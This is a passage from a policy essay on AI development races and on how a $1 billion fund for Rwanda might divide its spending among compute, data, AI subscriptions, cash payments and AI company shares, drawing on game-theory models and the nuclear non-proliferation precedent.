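Suppose *e* starts at 1 and the teams value a donation half as much as winning the money, so *d* is 0.5. A pledge of 90% cuts *e* to 0.18 and removes the risk entirely in the example above. A pledge of 10% cuts *e* only to 0.95, and the risk falls from 80% to 79%. Under the Windfall Clause's illustrative rates, a firm earning 2% of gross world product would give away about 10%. That may be a good way to fund clinics, but on these assumptions it would do almost nothing to slow a race. A pledge also does less for safety the more the teams dislike the causes it funds, and it does nothing if they see the donations as no better than a disaster (*d* = 1).

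Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should take effect only once every competitor has signed. They find that firms would often gain by joining, especially when the race is very dangerous, because each would prefer a smaller prize to a disaster. But they acknowledge that a winner might become powerful enough to ignore the pledge.

### How far to trust the model

The model assumes that one winner takes the whole prize, that safety precautions always slow a team down, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that every team feels the same enmity. It covers a single contest, with no regulators and no chance to punish a team that cheats later. Real AI companies release many products and can learn from small accidents, so the percentages aren't forecasts.

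An inspector who publishes exactly how advanced each side is could make a race worse. In the model, with two teams, enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average risk is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and 67% if everybody knows everyone's. The risk rises because teams that know they are close cut safety to get ahead. When the sides deal with each other repeatedly, though, inspections also let each side find out whether the other is keeping its word. An inspector could report whether each side has complied without revealing how advanced it is.

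In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a game in which they chose repeatedly between safe development and a faster, riskier kind. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, seeing an opponent take the unsafe option nearly doubled the odds of doing the same. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, though that result depended on how the data were analysed. This fits the idea that rivalry drives risk-taking, but a setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

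*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize but share the risk of catastrophe. They rush through the most dangerous period in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra catastrophe risk if racing at full speed has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and for 44% if that chance is 25%. Most of the rest arises because each company ignores the danger it creates for the others. These shares depend partly on the model's set-up, because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the companies race at an assumed speed.

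In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds them all. The White House Accord, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties, so it doesn't slow the race. If the companies published every discovery immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow down. This would share the technology as fully as possible, but it would also give the discoveries to anyone who wanted to misuse them.

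### Paying a rival with money or with technology

Stafford and Trager (2022) explain in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper, why paying a rival not to race may fail. Suppose a leading country would pay $10 billion a year to avoid a race with a rival two years behind. As the gap grows, the rival becomes less of a threat, and the leader might pay only $3 billion at five years and nothing at ten. Expecting this, the rival will want to start racing again while it still has a chance, so the leader has little reason to begin paying. A single large payment doesn't help either, because the rival can take the money and race anyway.

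Sharing technology can work better because it keeps the rival close to the leader in capability. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader shares its ordinary discoveries and the rival gives up the most dangerous research. The rival can still return to the race if the leader stops sharing, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its promise. Such a deal can hold even when one side can't fully observe the other. But when the rewards of winning are high, the deal fails if the rival has almost caught up, because it won't want to stop, or if it is far behind, because it has little to offer.

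Sharing technology can also draw a weaker country into the race. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of competition between states, such a country uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

Rwanda isn't about to build a frontier model, so it can't ask for much in return for not building one. A deal that rewards countries for not racing to build frontier models will mainly benefit middle powers with chips and engineers, and some of the money may come from programmes meant for the poorest. Rwanda could still offer something useful, such as refusing to host unregulated data centres or helping to stop the resale of chips. But its claim to health aid doesn't depend on how dangerous it could become, so a donor should keep the budget for clinics separate from the budget for persuading rivals not to race.

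### The nuclear precedent

Governments have tried this kind of bargain with nuclear technology. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and in return could get help with civilian uses such as power stations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations, gives technical help and inspects nuclear sites.

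The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed by the end of 1966 to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but their original plan didn't include sharing civilian technology. Other countries, some of which could have built a bomb within a decade, objected to a permanent division between those that had the weapons and those that didn't. The superpowers therefore revised the treaty to guarantee the exchange of civilian technology. As Stafford and Trager's model would predict, countries fairly close to the leaders had the most bargaining power.

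About 40 countries now have the ability to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. In the early 1960s, President Kennedy warned of a much faster spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped limit it, but so did military alliances, because a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb.

The sharing itself has a worse record. India, which never signed the treaty, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, and eventually to get them. Countries that already wanted a bomb may have been keener to ask for help, so the help may not be the whole cause. One of those studies also found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons programme.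 After India's test, most suppliers began to require recipients to accept treaty obligations first, and the prospect of nuclear technology then persuaded some countries to join.

An AI bargain would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Inspectors can measure uranium and seal equipment, but a person can copy a model's weights onto a few disks. A power station also looks different from a bomb, whereas the same AI model may help one user find a drug and another design a poison. Shared computing time is probably a better basis for a bargain than shared weights, because large data centres are easier to find and inspect, and the supplier can cut off access if the recipient breaks the rules.

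The countries with nuclear weapons haven't fully kept their side of the bargain either. They promised to work towards disarmament but set no date, and Dennis and colleagues note that the resulting inequality has become more contentious over time. Miotti's draft AI treaty has the same weakness. It sets exact limits on computing power, but its duty to share benefits is only to "collaborate in good-faith" on ways of spreading them. A country asked to accept such limits should insist on equally exact promises in return, such as a fixed number of GPU-hours each year from suppliers in at least two countries, backed by a deposit that it keeps if they don't deliver.

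## Comparing and combining the routes on a fixed budget

A country that can bargain for a fixed number of GPU-hours should first ask what else the same money would buy. Suppose a fund has $1 billion to spend in Rwanda, or about $71 for each of the country's 14 million people. It can choose a sensible mix more easily if it first works out what it would get by spending everything on chips, on subscriptions or on cash payments.

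### What $1 billion buys

The price of computing time depends on how the fund rents it. In mid-October 2026, renting an H100 chip cost $2.74 an hour in completed transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A composite price in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, is $2.82, close to the transaction price. A fund that paid the advertised price would get about a fifth less computing time than one that bargained.

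The fund could buy ChatGPT Go subscriptions at $60 a year each, the price in the product's cheaper markets. Through the API, a question and answer of 500 tokens each would cost 0.9 cents at the earlier price of $18 for a million tokens in and a million out. That price dates from January 2025, so the fund could probably buy more now. If enrolling families, checking for fraud and paying transfer fees takes 15% of the cash budget, each $1,000 payment costs the fund $1,176.

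The results below are original calculations from these prices and assumptions, not figures that any of the sources gives.

| What the fund buys | At these prices | If the price halves | If people use only a fifth of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 time at $2.74 an hour | 365 million GPU-hours | 730 million | 73 million useful hours, at $13.70 each |
| ChatGPT Go at $60 a year | 16.7 million subscriptions | 33.3 million | 3.3 million active users, at $300 each |
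| API questions at 0.9 cents each | 111 billion | 222 billion | 22 billion, with $800 million left to spend |
| $1,000 household payments | 850,000 households | 919,000, if delivery costs halve | Other families get the unclaimed money |

The computing time would run about 41,700 chips for a year, which is more chips than India's national pool has. Rwanda has far too few engineers to use it. Yet the same $1 billion might pay for only one attempt at a frontier model, since Dennis and colleagues expected leading developers to spend up to that much on compute for a single training run by 2027.

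The fund could also buy more subscriptions than Rwanda has people, but only about 5.2 million people could use one if internet use there matches the 37% rate for sub-Saharan Africa. Serving all of them for a year would cost $311 million. The API budget would cover 22 questions a day for every Rwandan.

Cash has no such limit. At four people to a household, 850,000 payments would reach 3.4 million people, about a quarter of the country, though many poor families would not yet have been paid. The number reached also depends less on the assumptions. If delivery took 25% of the budget, the fund would still reach 750,000 households, whereas low take-up could cut the number of active subscribers by four fifths.

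Halving AI prices does little for a fund that already has more GPU-hours and subscriptions than people can use. Low take-up matters more than price, except where the fund pays per API query.

AI prices also don't all move together. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) reports that token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose. Cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic brought token prices down, while chips became scarce. The price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, and chips available without a contract sold out.

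Rents can also jump within weeks. On the trading platform Ornn, the price of an hour on an H100 rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September, according to 정 (2026), *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. A fund that spent its $1 billion at the end of that month would have bought 67 million fewer GPU-hours than one that spent it at the start. By November rents were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. These swings are another reason to buy compute in stages.

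### When help in kind beats cash

A family given $60 can spend it on a subscription or on something else, so it does at least as well with the money as with the subscription itself, as long as it can buy the subscription at the price the fund would pay. Dennis and colleagues likewise suggest that recipients may value money more than goods or services that cost the same.

Delivering cash costs money, so the fund can't compare cash and a subscription dollar for dollar. If delivery takes the assumed 15%, the $60 for a subscription would put $51 in a family's hands, so the subscription is the better gift only if the family would choose it over $51. Few families would where the average income is $1,145 a year or less. If the fund could negotiate a price of $30 that individuals can't get, the subscription would need to be worth only about $26 to the family. For a nurse's account, the fund should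 compare the benefit to her patients with what the same money would do for them if spent on medicine or staff time.

The argument for cash fails when many people share a large fixed cost. On the earlier estimate, 200 hours of Kinyarwanda recordings would cost a little under $50,000, however many people later use the products built on them. That is about a third of a cent for each Rwandan, but nobody could buy speech recognition with their share alone. Someone has to pay the whole amount first, and companies probably have little commercial reason to do so for Kinyarwanda.

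Some useful things also have no individual buyers, because people can benefit without paying. Once a dataset is public, any start-up can download it for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to fund it. Similarly, every clinic gains from published tests of whether an AI medical assistant gives safe advice in Kinyarwanda, but no single clinic will want to pay for them.

Money is also of little use where nobody will sell people what they need. Households in a village without a signal can't each buy a piece of a mobile mast, and foreign cloud companies may not accept a developer's local payment card. The fund can sometimes solve this without providing the product itself. For example, it could sign a contract with a cloud company, let developers pay through a local office, and give them money to spend there or elsewhere.

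Finally, some donors will give only in kind. A cloud company with idle chips might offer credits with a list price of $10 million that cost it $1 million to supply. Since the company would not give cash instead, the recipients should compare the credits with getting nothing. They should still decline if using the credits would take up engineers who are needed more elsewhere. Such offers will probably be easier to get when cloud companies have more unsold capacity than they did in early 2026.

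Data fits these exceptions best, because its costs are shared and an open collection has no natural buyer. Compute fits less well. A developer with a grant can rent exactly the hours she needs, so the main reasons to provide compute instead of money are bulk discounts, shared support staff and missing payment systems. A general chatbot subscription hardly fits unless the company will donate subscriptions but not money. A clinic assistant in a neglected language fits much better, since building and testing it is a shared cost and the health service can use it on behalf of people who would never buy it.

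### Whether to share before the profits arrive

The case for cash assumes that the main problem is a lack of money. The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation, thinks a lack of power matters too. In CIP's *Predistribution over Redistribution*, Saffron Huang and Sam Manning, who also co-wrote the GovAI report, argue for spreading ownership, skills and AI inputs before profits arise. They object to the Windfall Clause mainly because it takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated.

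Huang and Manning ask readers to imagine a company with profits equal to 10% of world output. Perhaps tens of thousands of employees would control it, while billions of people, many of them out of work, depended on its donations. The company might get its promise to donate overturned, or ignore it. It might also feel little pressure to compromise, because employers who no longer need many workers have less to fear from them. Huang and Manning conclude that sharing money afterwards leaves in place the forces that keep producing inequality.

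They understate the donation the clause would require by a factor of about ten. They say that this company would donate about 1.81% of its profits, but under the illustrative rates, 1.81% is the donation as a share of *world output*. As a share of profits, it is about 18%. The company would still keep more than four fifths of its profits, so the point about power still holds.

Their historical comparison is harder to interpret. The Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, had revenue of at most 0.4% of world output in the 1970s, but the US government still considered it too big and broke it up. Huang and Manning think governments would probably split, regulate or nationalise an AI company before it owed much under the clause. That would make the clause less useful, but it would also mean states can deal with concentrated power after it appears. They acknowledge that this may not require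 entirely new policies.

The strongest reply is that early sharing of compute and training first helps people who can already write software, while a mother who needs to pay for a hospital birth can't wait for a start-up to succeed. Huang and Manning also prefer equal opportunity beforehand to equal outcomes afterwards, an approach that works only while people can earn a living from their opportunities. If AI can do a translator's job, training more people as translators won't help them much. Shares in AI companies would keep their value in that situation, but many skills might not.

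A fund of this size can't buy much power either. At early December prices, $1 billion would buy less than 0.05% of Anthropic. If the fund spent 3% of the value of its shares each year, Rwandans would get about $2 each a year and have no say in what Anthropic builds. Furendal (2024) points out in *Collective ownership of AI* that managers usually hold the real control even in companies with many shareholders, and that a small political elite can capture public ownership where the state isn't under democratic control. Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling where private AI wealth threatens democratic institutions. Governments with jurisdiction over the companies can act on that argument far more effectively than a fund for Rwanda can.

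The fund could still give Rwandans some control over the AI they use. Furendal describes a "public option", an AI service that a government provides to everyone at a reasonable fixed price. Rwanda could offer one by running an open-weight model, without owning any part of the company that trained it.

Huang and Manning accept that redistribution may be necessary and present their ideas as a complement to it. In practice, their ideas and redistribution can be hard to tell apart. A family that spends a $1,000 payment on a sewing machine, for example, has received both a transfer and the means to earn income later.

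### The routes side by side

The table compares the routes as this fund would use them. "Reversibility" means how easily a donor can stop or take back the help.

| | Compute | Data | Finished systems | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Weeks to rent, years to build; longer before a useful product appears | Perhaps a year to collect and check, then time to build a product | Days for an existing product | Weeks, once families have enrolled |
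| Reach | Developers first | Developers first, then speakers of the language | People who are online, or whose nurse or teacher is | Almost anyone with a basic phone |
| Flexibility | Many uses, but only in computing | Narrow, though any number of teams can use it | Whatever the product can do | Anything on sale |
| Recipient control | High with owned chips, low with cloud credits | High if local people set the licence | Low, except with open weights | High |
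| Security risk | Moderate; the host can monitor large jobs | Low for ordinary speech, high for dangerous biology | Low for a narrow tool, high for a very capable open model | Low |
| Reversibility | Easy for cloud credits, hard for chips | Impossible for copies people have downloaded | Easy for accounts, impossible for open weights | Hard after payment; a donor can cancel later payments |
| Dependence on a future windfall | None, if the fund already has the money | None, unless it relies on royalties | None, though today's low prices may not last | None for cash in hand; complete for the Windfall Clause |

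Phillips reports that companies are charging less for AI than it costs them to provide it, so low prices may not last. A clinic that can barely afford its AI assistant now should have a cheaper model ready.

### Choosing a mix for three futures

The fund could spend $200 million a year for five years and adjust each year's spending as the effects of AI become clearer, so it doesn't have to rely on a single forecast. These amounts, in millions of dollars, are a judgement about priorities.

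| Yearly spending | Starting mix | AI becomes a cheap tool | A few firms keep the profits | Many people lose their wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household payments | 110 | 120 | 90 | 180 |
| Connections, devices and training | 35 | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| AI tools for clinics and schools | 10 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Local data and compute | 10 | 5 | 30 | 0 |
| Shares in AI companies | 35 | 0 | 50 | 0; sell earlier holdings |

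Household payments get the largest share at the start because they are useful in all three futures, and the Kenyan trials found large gains from cash while the trial of a clinic assistant found no clear benefit to patients. The $110 million would reach about 94,000 households a year. Data and compute get $10 million because Rwanda has few teams to use them. If half of that paid for recordings and staff, the other $5 million would buy 1.8 million GPU-hours, enough for three language projects the size of Britain's UK-LLM.

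**AI as a cheap general tool.** The market in 2026 looked most like this. Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Phillips that businesses can do a lot of work with a fairly cheap model, and that the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most. If that continues, Rwandans who are online won't need help to buy AI, and the fund should pay for connections, phones and training for everyone else. AI shares would be a poor investment for the fund, because competition would pass the gains to users.

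**If a few firms hold the profits,** a share of those profits is worth more, and so is an alternative supplier. The fund would buy more AI shares and help local engineers run open-weight models, so that Rwanda could refuse a bad price. Dennis and colleagues describe a similar multilateral "AI Growth Bond", in which a public body buys shares along the AI supply chain and pays dividends abroad. Spreading the money among chip makers, cloud companies and developers makes sense because nobody knows which of them will keep the profits. If a $50 million holding grew tenfold, it would pay for two and a half more years of the whole programme. If it fell 53%, as shares do in the Norwegian fund's stress test, the fund would lose about $27 million.

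**If many people lost their wages**, families would need regular payments, which the fund could not provide for long. Paying $50 a month to a million people would cost about $700 million a year, including delivery. Even if none of the $1 billion had been spent, it would run out in 17 months. The fund could support people while governments arranged lasting funding, such as higher taxes or a much larger public shareholding.

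In this future, competition could also make AI cheap and keep AI companies' profits low. The Windfall Clause would then pay nothing and AI shares would pay little, so Rwandans who had lost their jobs would have to rely on their own government or on foreign taxpayers. This risk is a good reason to keep part of the fund in assets other than AI shares.

### When to move the money

The fund should choose its signals in advance and publish them, so that a persuasive supplier can't talk it into a change. It could start with these:

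- **Token prices halve in a year, but the share of people online barely changes.** Move money from AI subscriptions to connections and devices. Silicon Data's *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)* tracks a blended price every day across frontier and open-weight models.
- **Fewer than half of the accounts are active after three months.** Stop renewing them, and find out why people gave up before buying more.
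- **A one-year H100 contract costs more than $3 an hour.** Postpone large computing projects. If the price falls back to $1.70, the low of October 2025, reserve a year's supply.
- **Token prices rise for six months while chip rents fall.** AI companies are probably keeping more of the gains, so buy more shares and strengthen the open-weight alternative. In 2026 the opposite happened.
- **Wage earners' incomes fall by 10% in a year without a drought or an ordinary recession.** Move to monthly payments and start selling AI shares.

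The thresholds are rough, and a fund should adjust them to local conditions. It should use three-month averages for prices, because a jump like September's in chip rents can reverse before a new contract begins. It should track wages and account use through its own phone surveys and records, since national statistics may arrive a year too late.

Spreading the money over five years allows these changes, but it also makes some families wait until the fifth year for help they need now. If the early payments work as well as those in Kenya and there is no sign of a large loss of wages ahead, the fund should speed up the payments.
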